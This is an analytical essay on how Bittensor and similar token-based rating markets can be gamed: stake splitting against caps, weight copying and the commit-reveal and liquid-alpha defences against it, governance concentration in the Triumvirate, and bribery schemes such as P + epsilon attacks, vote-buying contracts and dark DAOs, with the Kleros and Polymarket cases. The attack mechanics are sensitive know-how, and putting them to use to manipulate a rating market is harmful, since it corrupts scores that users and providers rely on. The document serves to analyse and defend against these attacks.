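To make majorities harder to assemble, Lui and Sun propose capping the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile. When they applied this cap to the historical records, the median share of wallets needed for a majority rose from 1–2% to about 20%. In a full subnet, that means about fifty wallets instead of three to five.

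The holders of the wallets in those records had no chance to react to the cap. If the cap is 10 tokens, a holder with 100 can split them among ten wallets and keep all of his influence. The cap therefore brings back the motive for Sybil attacks that stake weighting had removed.

Lui and Sun also tested a gentler method, raising each stake to a power below 1, such as its square root, but it has the same problem. With square roots, 100 tokens in one wallet carry a weight of 10, while four wallets with 25 tokens each carry 5 apiece, or 20 in total. Holders gain by splitting their stake under any rule that gives large stakes less than proportional weight, and by pooling it under any rule that gives them more, so only strictly proportional weight removes both incentives.

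Anyone splitting their stake on Bittensor must register each extra account and get it one of the 256 places. A cap could work if the extra accounts cost more than the influence was worth, or if validators had to prove that they were different people. Either way, the network would again depend on making accounts scarce. A cap could still be useful against large holders who do not intend to cheat and would not bother to split their stake.

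### Since the redesign

Lui and Sun's data end the day before Bittensor introduced Dynamic TAO, a redesign of how the network distributes its token, TAO. Until then, the 64 largest validators had decided how much each subnet received. Each subnet now has its own token, and purchases and sales of that token affect the subnet's share of new TAO. By March 2026 there were 128 subnets, whose tokens were worth about $1.4 billion in total, or $11 million for the average subnet. At that price, half of an average subnet's tokens would cost between $5 million and $6 million. Buying that many would push up the price, but many subnets are smaller than average, and an attacker would need fewer tokens if some holders didn't stake theirs.

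Newer figures on stake concentration are scarce. TAO Outsider, an undated blog and a weak source, reports that the ten largest validators hold about 34% of all stake. If they held the same share in each subnet, they could not set the median by themselves, though they could come close to the 40% in Bittensor's attack scenario.

FlowSniper's *The Subnet Hierarchy* examined the 25 largest commercial validators in the year to June 12, 2026, and found that each worked on at least 108 of the 128 subnets. The same four paid delegators the best returns on 91% of subnets. FlowSniper is a trading service that delegates to one of the four by default. It measured returns, not votes, so the 91% figure is not evidence of who controls a majority. The overlap is more important because an agreement among a few companies that judge nearly every market could affect most of Bittensor at once.

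Large validators also tend to attract more stake. Bittensor's *Root Reborn*, a plan to change how validators invest their delegators' rewards, says that on the root network, where holders stake TAO itself, "stake gravitates to size, and size compounds." The plan's cap of one sixteenth applies to purchases of a single holding within a validator's fund, and Bittensor does not describe it as a limit on the validator's own stake.

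The company Yuma, one of the largest validators, opposed the plan in June 2026. It had more than 800,000 TAO staked with it, about 8% of the TAO in circulation based on March 2026 prices. According to TAO Daily's *Yuma Weighs In on Root Reborn's Design*, Yuma warned that validators could direct money to subnets they had invested in, or take side payments from subnet operators. Yuma was describing conflicts of interest that the plan might create, and did not allege that anyone had colluded.

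Well-documented cases of validators conspiring to inflate scores are hard to find. Own Your Mind, a weak source, says the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind Bittensor's development, used its stake to bring down a meme-coin subnet by 98%. If so, one large holder acted alone, which is not collusion among validators.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that collusion is rare. Under the procedure that the validator Crucible Labs published for alleged exploits, the accuser must supply proof and the subnet's owner then investigates, so an owner who had joined the scheme would be investigating their own conduct. Bittensor's *Code of Conduct* relies on validators to police the subnets, and the published version had not yet settled where to report violations.

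### Covenant AI's exit

On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI, one of the best-known developers on Bittensor, announced that it was leaving the network, which it had used to train the large language model Covenant-72B. In The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling a network that Steeves claimed he no longer ran. Dare said that Steeves had suspended the flow of new tokens to Covenant's subnets, removed the team's power to moderate its own channels, and shut down its subnet infrastructure. He also alleged that Steeves had sold tokens in large, visible amounts to pressure the company during disputes. TAO, Bittensor's token, fell from $338 to $285 within two hours.

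Steeves denied the charges the next day. "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions," he wrote, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's three subnets because the subnets weren't running, and that the sales had affected emissions only as anyone's trades do. The sales amounted to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. Steeves acknowledged that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that Steeves described as honest criticism, but said he had later restored Dare's ability to delete posts. He said he didn't know what the charge about infrastructure referred to. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the three-person group that approves changes to the network.

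Under Dynamic TAO, a large holder without special powers can reduce a subnet's income by selling the subnet's token. Steeves could therefore have reduced Covenant's emissions this way even if his denial is accurate. Public records would show what he sold and when, but not whether he intended the sales as punishment.

The evidence about the three-person group is firmer. Bittensor's *Governance* states that the Opentensor Foundation's three keys control all privileged operations, including upgrades to the blockchain's software, and that token holders have no on-chain vote. By late May 2026, the group, called the Triumvirate, could also switch off part of a subnet's emissions. That month the developer unconst (2026), in *Restrict sudo_set_subnet_emission_enabled to root origin*, proposed removing subnet owners' access to the switch so that only the Triumvirate could use it. The proposal doesn't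 show that the switch existed in April, that Steeves could use it without the other key holders, or that anyone used it against Covenant. An undated repost, *Bittensor Cleans House*, attributes to Steeves a policy of pausing emissions to inactive subnets, which would be relevant if we knew when he announced it.

The argument for Yuma Consensus is that honest validators with a majority of the stake outvote colluders and earn more than they do. This assumes that the formula decides who gets paid. If a few key holders can stop a subnet's emissions or replace the formula, honest validators can have 90% of the stake and still lose their income. An attacker could then persuade or hack the key holders instead of buying half of the stake. Validators may also avoid scores that displease the key holders for fear of punishment, even if the key holders never use their power.

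The same power could be useful in an emergency. If colluders gained 51% of a subnet's stake, the formula would keep paying them, whereas the Triumvirate could cut them off. But users would then rely on three key holders to recognise collusion and act fairly, much as they would on a company that manages its own raters.

Steeves responded to Covenant's departure by proposing that subnet ownership should depend on how long a team commits to locking up its tokens. TAO Daily's *Locked Stake & Conviction* described this as protection from founders who sell their tokens and leave. The plan would let a community replace an absent owner, but it would still need the Triumvirate. According to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*, someone with privileged access still had to switch on the takeovers.

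Bittensor also plans to have other participants review the Triumvirate's decisions. Two of the Triumvirate's three members would have to approve a proposal before it went to the reviewers. There would be at most 32 reviewers, drawn from leading subnet owners and the root validators with the most stake. The proposal would take effect automatically unless at least 51% voted against it. Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, last updated in August 2026, still listed the system as unreleased. Even after release, the review will add no check on the Triumvirate until the reviewers' seats are filled.

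## Validators who copy scores instead of evaluating

A validator can take advantage of Yuma Consensus without colluding with anyone. Bittensor publishes every validator's scores so that anyone can check the payments. A validator can therefore skip the evaluation and submit the stake-weighted median of the other validators' scores as its own. Bittensor calls scores "weights", so it calls this practice "weight copying".

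Copying saves the cost of evaluating and can also earn a validator more. Suppose validators with 95% of a subnet's stake score provider A at 0.6 and provider B at 0.4. A validator with the other 5% asks different questions and honestly arrives at 0.7 and 0.3. The network cuts her 0.7 to the consensus of 0.6, so she gains nothing from scoring A higher, while her low score for B gives her a smaller bond in B. She gets about 4.5% of the dividends, even if her questions were better than everyone else's. A copier with the same stake would have submitted 0.6 and 0.4 and received 5%.

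According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large validators that copied scores used to earn more per token than any single honest validator. Higher returns attract delegators, who give the copiers still more stake.

Copiers also reduce the stake that colluders need. If copiers hold 60% of the stake and follow the median of the validators who still evaluate, colluders can control the subnet with just over 20% of the stake instead of 50%, because they need only a majority of the remaining 40%. Mentat Minds likewise warns in an undated essay that copiers make it easier for one working validator to skew the consensus. If the copiers instead repeat the whole subnet's previous consensus, their majority keeps the median where it was, and a provider who improves gains nothing.

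### The copier's choice

Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper, models validation as a game repeated every round. Each validator decides whether to evaluate the providers and what to report. Validator i's total payoff is

uᵢ = Σₜ γᵗ × (Dᵢ(t) − μ × aᵢ(t))

where Dᵢ(t) is its dividend in round t, μ the cost of evaluating all the providers, and aᵢ(t) is 1 if it evaluates and 0 if it doesn't. The discount factor γ makes later rounds count for less. Honest work pays only if it raises the dividend by more than μ.

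A validator's dividend depends on its bonds. Giving a provider a higher score increases the validator's bond to that provider, but only up to the consensus score, because the network clips anything above it. A validator therefore earns the most in a single round by reporting the consensus score.

This result assumes that clipped scores earn no bonds and that the validator's own scores don't change what providers earn. The second assumption is reasonable for a validator with 5% of the stake but not for one with 40%. The proof also leaves out the rule that a validator's scores must add up to 1, which matters only if the consensus scores add up to more than 1.

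### Sealed scores

Opentensor's main remedy is commit-reveal, in which validators submit sealed scores and open them later. The original version works as follows:

1. The validator evaluates the providers and picks a long random number.
2. It puts the scores and the random number through a one-way function, called a hash function, and publishes the resulting code before a deadline.
3. After the deadline, it publishes the scores and the random number.
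4. The network hashes them again. If the result matches the code, the scores count. If it doesn't match, or the validator reveals nothing, the validator's scores from the previous round stay in force.

The random number is necessary because the same scores always produce the same hash. Without it, a copier could keep a list of old hashes and the scores later revealed for them, and recognise when a validator submitted the same scores again. A copier could also hash likely scores until one matched. That would be especially easy in a scheme like that of *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), where each evaluator seals a single score for a model. If the score were a whole number from 0 to 100, a copier would need at most 101 attempts. The scheme therefore adds a random number too.

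When validators revealed their own scores, they could also cheat by waiting for the others to reveal theirs, then revealing their own only if that would improve their standing. Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* explains that the fourth version of the system prevents this by revealing all scores automatically.

Bittensor uses time-lock encryption, which relies on drand, a network of computers that jointly publishes a new digital signature every three seconds. The validator's software encrypts the scores so that only the signature from a chosen future moment can unlock them. Until then, according to Bittensor's *Timelock*, nobody can decrypt them, including the validator who wrote them. This depends on drand's operators not colluding to produce a signature early. Once the signature appears, the blockchain decrypts the scores and uses them in the next calculation.

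At the minimum setting, scores stay hidden for one scoring round of about 72 minutes, according to Bittensor's *commit_reveal_weights_enabled*. A subnet's owner can extend this to 100 rounds, or five days. Copiers can still read old scores, but these may no longer match the consensus.

Opentensor proves that this can make copying unprofitable in a favourable case. Provider performance switches at random between two states, and every honest validator sees the current one, so last round's scores are wrong half the time. If being wrong costs a copier ε, its average loss is ε/2, and honest evaluation is more profitable when it costs less than ε/2. Real rankings are usually more predictable, so copiers would lose less.

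### A copier on 30 subnets

Opentensor tested copying on real rankings, using the recorded scores and stakes of 30 subnets over almost two days in May 2024. It added an imaginary validator with 5% of the stake on each subnet, which always submitted the latest consensus it could see. It then varied the delay from zero to 22.8 hours and compared the copier's dividend per token with the median validator's.

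| Shortest delay at which the copier earned less than the median validator | Subnets |
|---|---|
| 1.2 hours | 2, 10, 12, 16, 31 |
| 3.6 hours | 7, 32 |
| 6 hours | 17 |
| 8.4 hours | 4, 23, 24 |
| 10.8 hours | 8, 19, 27 |
| 13.2 hours | 15, 30 |
| 15.6 hours | 14, 22 |
| 22.8 hours | 3, 18 |
| No tested delay was long enough | 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 20, 21, 26, 28, 29 |

Delegators have a reason to leave a copier that earns less than the median, but the copier may still prefer to copy rather than stop validating and delegate its own tokens to an honest validator. That validator would keep 18% of the dividends by default, so copying would be the worse choice only if it earned less than 82% of the median, which didn't happen on any of the 30 subnets.

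Copying can still pay better than evaluating when the copier earns less than the median, because that comparison leaves out the cost of evaluating. With a long enough delay, the copier's rate fell to 95% of the median on subnets 10, 16, 24, 31 and 32. A validator there would do better by evaluating only if the work cost less than 5% of the median dividend. *Solving the Free-Rider Problem in Bittensor* (Liu, Yu and Steeves, 2024) reports that, in the same kind of simulation, increasing the delay from zero to about 18 hours reduced the copier's relative rate by 0% to 11%.

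On most of the 20 subnets where a delay worked, the copier's rate had largely stopped falling after six hours. But 12 of the 20 needed more than six hours to bring the rate below the median validator's, so the copier was probably only slightly worse off than the median validator on many of them. The longest delay was half as long as the period the data covered, which leaves few independent observations for testing it.

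A copier's scores are out of date, while an honest validator's scores vary with the questions she happened to ask. Copying pays when the consensus changes less during the delay than honest validators' scores typically differ from it. Opentensor's results fit this explanation, as the copier tended to do worse on subnets where validators agreed closely.

### When sealing fails

If provider rankings barely change, validators can copy old scores with little loss of accuracy. Bittensor acknowledges that "nothing can prevent weight copying" in that case, and advises subnet owners to design tasks that demand continuous improvement. But one provider may remain the best for months, and a market's ratings should be able to reflect that.

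Longer delays can disadvantage new providers. Bittensor protects them from removal for a limited period, which was 5,000 blocks (about 17 hours) on many of the subnets in the simulation. Subnets 3 and 18 used that period but needed a delay of 22.8 hours to discourage copying. Unless the subnet owner extended the protection, a new provider there could be removed before the network revealed the provider's first scores.

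Inference Labs objects in *Proof of Weights* (2024) that the delay also makes providers wait to learn how they are doing, and that copiers may predict the hidden scores. For example, if a provider's score has risen by two points a day for a week, a copier could add two points to yesterday's score instead of repeating it.

Sealing also can't stop validators from sharing scores by choice. One validator can do the evaluation and privately send the results to a partner before the deadline. Each adds a different random number, so their sealed submissions look unrelated, and when the scores are opened, the match could pass for honest agreement. Bittensor officially lets one validator lend its stake to another, but in September 2025 it introduced a fee on the resulting income. Validators who share scores privately avoid this fee. According to Bittensor's *Announcements and Developments*, it was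 to rise from 1% to 18% to favour validators who do the work.

Some subnets share scores openly. On subnet 77, token holders vote on which trading pools to support, and a central server turns the votes into scores. CreativeBuilds' *Subnet77 Liquidity Auction & Voting* describes how validators fetch these scores and submit them to the blockchain. Sealing the scores protects nothing here, because every validator already has them. Bittensor tells subnet owners in its code of conduct to avoid such servers.

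Validators can also avoid work without seeing anyone else's scores. *TRUST* (2025) describes a network whose auditors check the reasoning of language models step by step. Typically 70% to 85% of steps are correct, so an auditor can be right that often by approving every step unread. Sealed votes stop auditors from seeing how others are voting before they vote, but don't stop them from approving everything. *TRUST* proposes checking how approval rates vary with difficulty, since honest auditors approve hard steps less often.

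### Liquid alpha

Opentensor's second measure, liquid alpha, changes how quickly validators' bonds adjust by varying α, the weight given to the newly calculated bond relative to the old one. Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024) tested a version in which each provider's α depends on its consensus score and is normally between 0.7 and 0.9. Liquid alpha is meant to give validators who recognise a rising provider early a larger advantage over copiers who follow later.

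The researchers simulated two honest validators, with 98% and 1% of the stake, and a copier with 1%. One provider's score rose over three rounds while another's fell by the same amount, and the copier followed five rounds behind. When the first provider's score rose from 0 to 0.5, liquid alpha reduced the copier's share of dividends in round 5 from 0.0071 to 0.0053. Opentensor calls this a 33% reduction, but it is 25%. Liquid alpha kept working until round 18.

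When the score rose by only 0.1, the reduction was 6%, and from round 8 onwards liquid alpha helped the copier. Liquid alpha is therefore least effective where rankings change slowly, which is also where sealing is weakest.

Opentensor then used three days of real data from May 2024. Liquid alpha shortened the delay needed to deter copying by two to eight scoring rounds on eight subnets. On subnet 19, for example, the delay fell from 15 rounds to seven. The published results leave out subnets where neither measure was enough. On subnet 13, a delay of five rounds was now enough even without liquid alpha, although no delay had worked in the earlier simulation. The extra day of data may explain the difference. If so, the results for individual subnets are not very stable.

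Bittensor's *liquid_alpha_enabled* explains that in the current version, each pair of validator and provider now has its own rate, and bonds adjust faster the further the validator's score is from the consensus. It gives the ordinary rate, with liquid alpha switched off, as 0.1, whereas the 2024 simulations assumed 0.9. The simulations are therefore a poor guide to how well liquid alpha works today.

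Many subnets may not use Liquid Alpha. It is off by default, according to Bittensor's *Consensus-based Weights/Liquid Alpha*, and works only with Yuma3, a newer version of the consensus procedure. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus 3 (YC3) Migration Guide* sets no deadline for adopting Yuma3.

### Copying since 2025

Commit-reveal began as an option that subnet owners had to switch on. Bittensor's software includes *migrate_commit_reveal_settings.rs*, a one-time update that switched it on for every subnet except the root network. Another update, *migrate_disable_commit_reveal.rs*, switched it off everywhere. Neither file is dated, but the update that switched it on probably came later, because new subnets now start with commit-reveal on, according to the current documentation.

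Subnet owners can still turn off commit-reveal, and there seems to be no published count of how many have. In March 2026, in a discussion of *Proof of Weights* opened by HudsonGraeme (2024), a Bittensor developer wrote that some subnets were unable to use it. The team planned a more flexible version, in which a smart contract could decide when to reveal the scores.

There is equally little evidence on how many validators still copy. The Tao Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* reported in 2025 that TrustedStake, a company that invests users' tokens with validators, would no longer fund copiers. TrustedStake said the difference in returns between copiers and other validators was "now negligible" and gave its own service part of the credit, but the article gives no figures. Even if the returns are equal, copiers profit more because they don't pay for evaluation. In August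 2026, Bittensor was still telling subnet owners that they were responsible for making copying unprofitable.

Counting copiers would require a reliable way to recognise them. The block explorer Taostats shows suspected copiers' returns in red, according to its page *Weight Copying*. But Opentensor points out that an honest validator with a slow connection may always report a little later than the others and so look like a copier. When two validators' scores rise and fall in similar cycles, each can appear to be copying the other with a different delay. For tasks such as summarising text, where nobody later learns the right score, Opentensor suggests peer prediction, which pays raters according to how their reports compare.

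Inference Labs would instead require each validator to submit a zero-knowledge proof that it had applied the subnet's official formula to its measurements of the providers. The proof would contain the validator's identification number so that nobody else could reuse it, and subnet owners could discount scores submitted without a proof. Providers could also learn their approximate rank immediately, such as first to fifth, while their exact scores stayed sealed.

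The proof covers the formula but not the measurements. Inference Labs acknowledges that a copier could predict the consensus, invent measurements that lead to it, and produce a valid proof. In February 2026, a Bittensor developer suggested reviving the proposal, which was still open that April.

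## Paying validators to vote a certain way

A validator can do its own evaluation, seal its scores, prove that it applied the official formula, and still take a bribe for the scores it reports. The briber may be a provider or someone who has invested in one, and has to offer the validator more than it loses by misreporting.

In the earlier Bittensor example, honest validators give provider A 0.9 and provider B 0.1. Suppose the subnet pays 1,000 tokens a day to its providers in total and another 1,000 to its validators. B earns 100 tokens a day under honest scoring, but about 840 if validators with 51% of the stake reverse their scores. B's owner could therefore spend up to 740 tokens a day on bribes without losing money.

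A validator with 1% of the stake normally earns 10 tokens a day. How much it loses by reversing its scores depends on how many others do the same. In the worst case, the scheme narrowly fails and the validator earns about 3.3 tokens, while an honest validator of the same size earns 16.7 because the honest side collects the dividends that the other side loses. A bribe of 13.4 tokens covers that difference. B's owner can bribe 51 such validators for 683 tokens a day and still make a small profit, assuming the false scores last long enough for bonds to settle.

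Validators that vote with other people's tokens are much cheaper to bribe. By default, a Bittensor validator keeps 18% of the dividends on delegated stake. If it owns none of its stake, its worst loss is 2.4 tokens instead of 13.4, and B's owner can buy the majority for about 123 tokens a day. The delegators bear the rest of the loss, along with any fall in the token's price. The risk that delegators will leave if returns drop should make a validator more cautious, but its returns drop only if the scheme fails.

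### The P + epsilon attack

A briber can sometimes avoid paying. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, explained how in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), crediting the idea to Andrew Miller. In the simplest case, voters answer a yes-or-no question and everyone who sides with the majority earns P. Each voter tells the truth because she expects the others to do so. The truth is what economists call a Schelling point, an obvious answer that people can settle on without talking to each other.

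The briber promises P plus a small amount, ε, to anyone who votes falsely and ends up in the minority. A voter's income is then:

| | Majority votes truthfully | Majority votes falsely |
|---|---|---|
| She votes truthfully | P | 0 |
| She votes falsely | P + ε | P |

Voting for the false answer earns a voter ε more if she expects the truth to win, and P more if she expects the false answer to win. Self-interested voters therefore all vote for the false answer, so it wins and the briber owes nothing.

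With 101 voters, a reward of 10 tokens and an ε of 1, the most the briber could owe is 550 tokens, to 50 voters who vote falsely and narrowly lose. For the bribe to work, voters must believe that he would pay, so he has to lock up that sum or have a reputation to protect. They must also care only about their income from this vote, and nobody must be able to punish them later. Some may refuse out of honesty, or because they own tokens that would lose value.

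The voters could cheat the briber by agreeing that 51 of them will tell the truth and 50 will lie. Together they would collect 1,060 tokens instead of the usual 1,010. But each liar would get 11 tokens and each truth-teller 10, so anyone who expected the truth to win by more than one vote would rather lie, and the agreement would collapse. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* argues that even the basic voting game may be somewhat resistant to the attack, for example because someone who stands to lose from the false answer could make a counter-offer.

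Bittensor's formulas also reward agreement, so B's owner could make the same kind of promise. He would offer 13.4 tokens a day to each validator that reverses its scores, payable only if the scheme fails. He would need at most about 670 tokens in reserve for each day the offer stood. Once a clear majority had accepted, he could withdraw the offer, because any validator that returned to honest scoring would then be in the minority and lose income.

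### Contracts that buy votes

Vote buying is difficult in political elections because it is usually a crime, a secret ballot lets voters take the money and vote as they like, and voters can't be sure that the buyer will pay. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) explains why these obstacles are weaker on a blockchain. Buyers and sellers use pseudonyms, anyone can check how an account voted, and a smart contract can hold the bribe and release it automatically.

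The post includes a working contract for buying votes in CarbonVote, a poll in which Ethereum users voted with their ether. Users deposit ether in the contract, which votes as the buyer wishes and then returns the deposit with a share of the bribe. Anyone can add to the bribe fund, so people who want the same result can split the cost.

*Trustless Consensus Manipulation Through Bribing Contracts* describes contracts that bribe Ethereum's own validators. A validator submits its signed vote, and the contract checks the signature and pays. In 2025, a bribe of 0.09 ether, about $334, could be enough to replace a recent block if validators accepted any offer slightly above their normal reward. Validators had staked about $115 billion, but the briber only had to outbid the reward for voting honestly. Another contract pays validators to leave the network, which raises the briber's share of the stake.

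Such contracts are public, so everyone can see the offer and roughly how many people took it. A dark DAO hides both. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that runs itself through programs such as smart contracts. Members of a dark DAO use a wallet program that runs in a protected part of a computer's processor, and the processor can prove to the buyer which program it is running. The wallet program votes as the buyer instructs but cannot steal the member's tokens, and a similar program on the buyer's side guarantees payment. Even the organiser may not know how many members there are or how much money is behind them.

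Small holders have good reason to join because one small vote almost never decides the result, and they seem to lose nothing by selling it. The organiser can wait until the members have enough stake to win, so failed attempts may remain secret. In 2018, Hacking Distributed acknowledged practical obstacles, such as security flaws in the processors and the need for a licence from Intel, but expected them to shrink.

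Identity checks don't prevent any of this, because the votes come from real people, as they did in Idena's puppeteering. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure of decentralisation based on how similar voters' interests are. By that measure, a thousand token holders who accept the same bribe count almost as a single voter.

### Deposits, appeals and splits

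To make the P + epsilon attack more expensive, Buterin favours a large deposit from every voter. The closer the vote, the more of their deposits the minority would lose, up to the whole amount in a near tie. If each of the 101 voters deposits 1,000 tokens, the briber must also be able to cover the deposits that bribed voters would lose, which raises his reserve from 550 tokens to about 50,000. But if he wins, he still pays nothing and the honest voters lose their deposits. On Bittensor, validators that disagree with the majority lose only dividends, not deposits.

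Buterin also considers letting each round of voters decide who deserved a reward in the previous round, so that a briber would have to control later rounds too. But if voters expect the briber to buy control of a later round, they have a reason to vote as the briber wants now.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, propose having a trusted reviewer decide who loses a deposit in prediction markets, where people bet on events. If an attacker could gain G from a false result and needs a share α of the votes, the system accepts a question only when voters have put at least G/α at stake. With $1 million to gain and half of the votes needed, voters must stake at least $2 million in total. Attackers would then have to risk at least $1 million, which is as much as they could win. Voters can use the same stake for several questions, but the system doesn't count it in full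 for each.

Liu and colleagues prove that manipulation is then unprofitable, whether the voters have placed bets themselves or someone else is paying them. The proof assumes that somebody appeals every false result, that the reviewer always recognises it as false, and that each question has a well-defined correct answer.

Kleros, a token-based court on Ethereum, relies on a larger jury at each appeal to resist bribery. It draws jurors at random in proportion to their stake, and jurors who vote against the final ruling lose part of their stake to those who vote for it. *Accord* (Schuh, 2026), a design for a similar court on the Solana blockchain, explains that each appeal doubles the panel and adds one, so three jurors become seven, then 15, then 31. A briber who wins over two of the first three jurors must also win over a majority of each larger panel if the ruling is appealed.

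Appeals also reward a juror who is the only one on her panel to refuse a bribe. If a later panel overturns the ruling, she collects the deposits of all her bribed colleagues. According to Kleros' *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2*, the briber has to offer every juror more than that, so the reserve he needs grows with the square of the panel's size. He needs about six deposits for three jurors (three jurors times two colleagues each) and 930 for 31.

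Larger panels help only if most potential jurors are honest and competent. If each juror independently has a 60% chance of being right, a panel of three reaches the right verdict 65% of the time and a panel of 31 about 87%. If the chance is 40%, those figures fall to 35% and 13%.

Someone also has to find an appeal worthwhile. In the design that *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) analyses, people who dispute a false answer stake tokens on the true one and earn a 40% return if it prevails. Schuh gives the example of a $2,000 dispute that takes about four days and costs the filer $15. That cost and delay are reasonable for a contract dispute but not for a rating worth a few cents.

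If an attacker controls a majority of the tokens, no panel is large enough to stop them. The honest minority can then split the network and continue on a copy where the attacker's tokens don't count. Kleros keeps this as a last defence, and Hacking Distributed describes it as the only escape once money controls the votes. But users and exchanges have to choose between the two networks, which is too disruptive a response to one false score.

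### Votes that a buyer cannot check

Another defence is to prevent voters from proving how they voted. The sealed scores described in the previous section don't do this, because the network eventually opens them to everyone. Schuh adds that where voters open their own votes, a voter can prove hers even earlier by giving the buyer the vote and the random number that sealed it.

Cryptographers call a ballot receipt-free if the voter can't prove to anyone how she voted. The best-known design for blockchains is MACI, short for Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure. Voters send encrypted votes to a coordinator and can secretly replace the keys they sign them with. A voter can show a briber the vote he paid for, but he can't tell whether she had already replaced the key that signed it, which would make the vote invalid. The coordinator publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof that the count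 is correct. However, the coordinator can read the votes, so everyone has to trust it not to help a briber.

A dark DAO could still defeat this system if its program controlled the voter's key from the start. Hacking Distributed argues that when users create their own keys, only more trusted hardware can prevent that. It recommends treating blockchain votes as signals rather than decisions, which is impossible in a market that pays providers by their scores.

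Even if a rating market hides validators' scores, their pay can reveal them. If a validator earns P for agreeing with the majority and nothing otherwise, its income reveals how it voted. The market would have to hide payments too, but then outsiders could not check that it had paid the right people. A buyer can also bribe validators without proof of how they voted, by promising money to all of them if B comes first. Each validator would prefer to leave the lying to others, which weakens the offer but does not make it useless.

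### Cats on a list of dogs

In 2018 Kleros tested its court with Doges on Trial, a list meant to contain only pictures of the Shiba Inu from the "doge" meme. CoinDesk (2018) reported that anyone who got a cat onto the list could win two ether and a digital collectible. One contestant, Tristan Roberts, posted a picture of a cat and offered jurors 0.3 ether. He found that he would have to spend more on bribes than he could win.

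Jurors had to trust contestants like Roberts to pay. In seven other disputes, attackers used smart contracts to guarantee P + epsilon bribes. By Kleros' account, jurors accepted the bribe in only about a fifth of the 163 votes they cast in rounds where accepting it could not cost them anything.

In the longest of these disputes, the briber promised to pay only the jurors in whichever round turned out to be the last. That kept his reserve small, but a dispute could run to six rounds, and jurors in the first five couldn't know whether an appeal would follow and leave them unpaid.

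| Round | Bribe | Votes for the cat | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | None | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | Only if nobody appealed | 3 | 12 |
| 4 | Only if nobody appealed | 5 | 26 |
| 5 | Only if nobody appealed | 22 | 31 |
| 6 | Guaranteed | 24 | 98 |

The share of jurors voting for the cat fell from 42% in the fifth round to 20% in the sixth, although in theory the sixth round should have had the most jurors taking the bribe. A technical fault had kept some jurors from voting in the fifth round, which may have distorted its result.

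Kleros suggests that its early jurors wanted the project to succeed, that many didn't understand the bribe offer, and that they had little reason to trust an attacker's contract. Several jurors said the bribes were too small, so larger ones might have worked. Only 49 accounts had deposited tokens, and most jurors who faced several bribes either always accepted or always refused, so the 163 votes represent far fewer independent decisions.

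The briber sometimes won a round. In one dispute, two of three jurors voted for the cat in the second round. A community member appealed, and the next panel, which was not offered a bribe, rejected the cat 14 to 0.

### Polymarket's large voters

Some people trade votes openly. *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* examines LobbyFi, Event Horizon and other platforms for buying votes in DAOs, which are organisations run by their token holders.

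Much larger sums depend on votes at Polymarket, a prediction market. Someone proposes the result of a bet and posts a bond ($750 in 2025). If anyone disputes the proposal, holders of a token called UMA vote on it. In March 2025, on a bet worth about $7 million, they ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although it had not. CoinDesk (2025) reported that the market's probability of a deal jumped from 9% to 100% between March 24 and 25.

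According to Schuh, a single holder with about a quarter of the voting power changed the result. He voted with his own tokens and nobody is known to have paid him, so this was different from bribery. Nobody seems to have made a large profit either, according to *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*. Secret ballots would not have stopped him, because a holder who votes in his own interest doesn't have to prove his vote to a buyer. Deposits can deter both him and a briber, but only if someone with the power to confiscate them recognises the false vote.

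Concentrated voting power also makes bribery easier, because the buyer has fewer people to persuade. *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA votes and 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a ruling. It adds that smaller holders may be afraid to vote for the correct answer if a large holder has visibly backed the wrong one. By June 2026, nine holders had half the voting power, according to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026). UMA voters then had to decide whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran counted as the "permanent" end to hostilities that a contract required.

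Most Polymarket results never reach such a vote. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) studied a managed version of the system, in use since August 2025, in which a few accounts make most of the proposals. In November 2025, five accounts made 71% of proposals, and the first proposal matched the final result in 99.9% of settled cases. That agreement is weak evidence about the rare disputed cases, where a bribe would matter most.

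### Why a bought opinion is hard to expose

None of these cases involves a network that rates AI systems. The company Yuma warned about side payments to Bittensor validators but did not report an actual bribe. Such bribes would be hard to detect even if they were common, because a buyer can pay privately and the resulting scores look like genuine opinions.

If a validator reports that ether costs $3,300 while every exchange shows $3,000, anyone can prove the report wrong. Bribery is harder to prove when validators score the quality of a provider's work. Suppose honest validators give provider B an average of 50 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 15. A validator paid to add 10 points gives B a 60, but about a quarter of honest scores are at least that high. If it does this nine times in a row, its average is two standard errors above the honest average, so chance is an unlikely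 explanation, but the validator may simply like B's style.

Jurors in the Kleros trial disagreed honestly about some pictures. Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* describes eleven showing both a dog and a cat, of which the court accepted two and rejected nine. Another showed a doge of Venice, one of the city's former heads of state. A bribed vote on any of these would have looked sincere, so a reviewer would have had no clear grounds for confiscating a deposit. Auditors face the same difficulty unless they have a trusted answer to check votes against.

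Iolaus, a system for review sites, avoids the question of which ratings are honest. Molavi Kakhki, Kliman-Silver and Mislove (2013), in *Iolaus*, count each rating only in relation to the same person's other ratings. If she has given n ratings, the one in position i, counting from the lowest, becomes

(i − 0.5)/n

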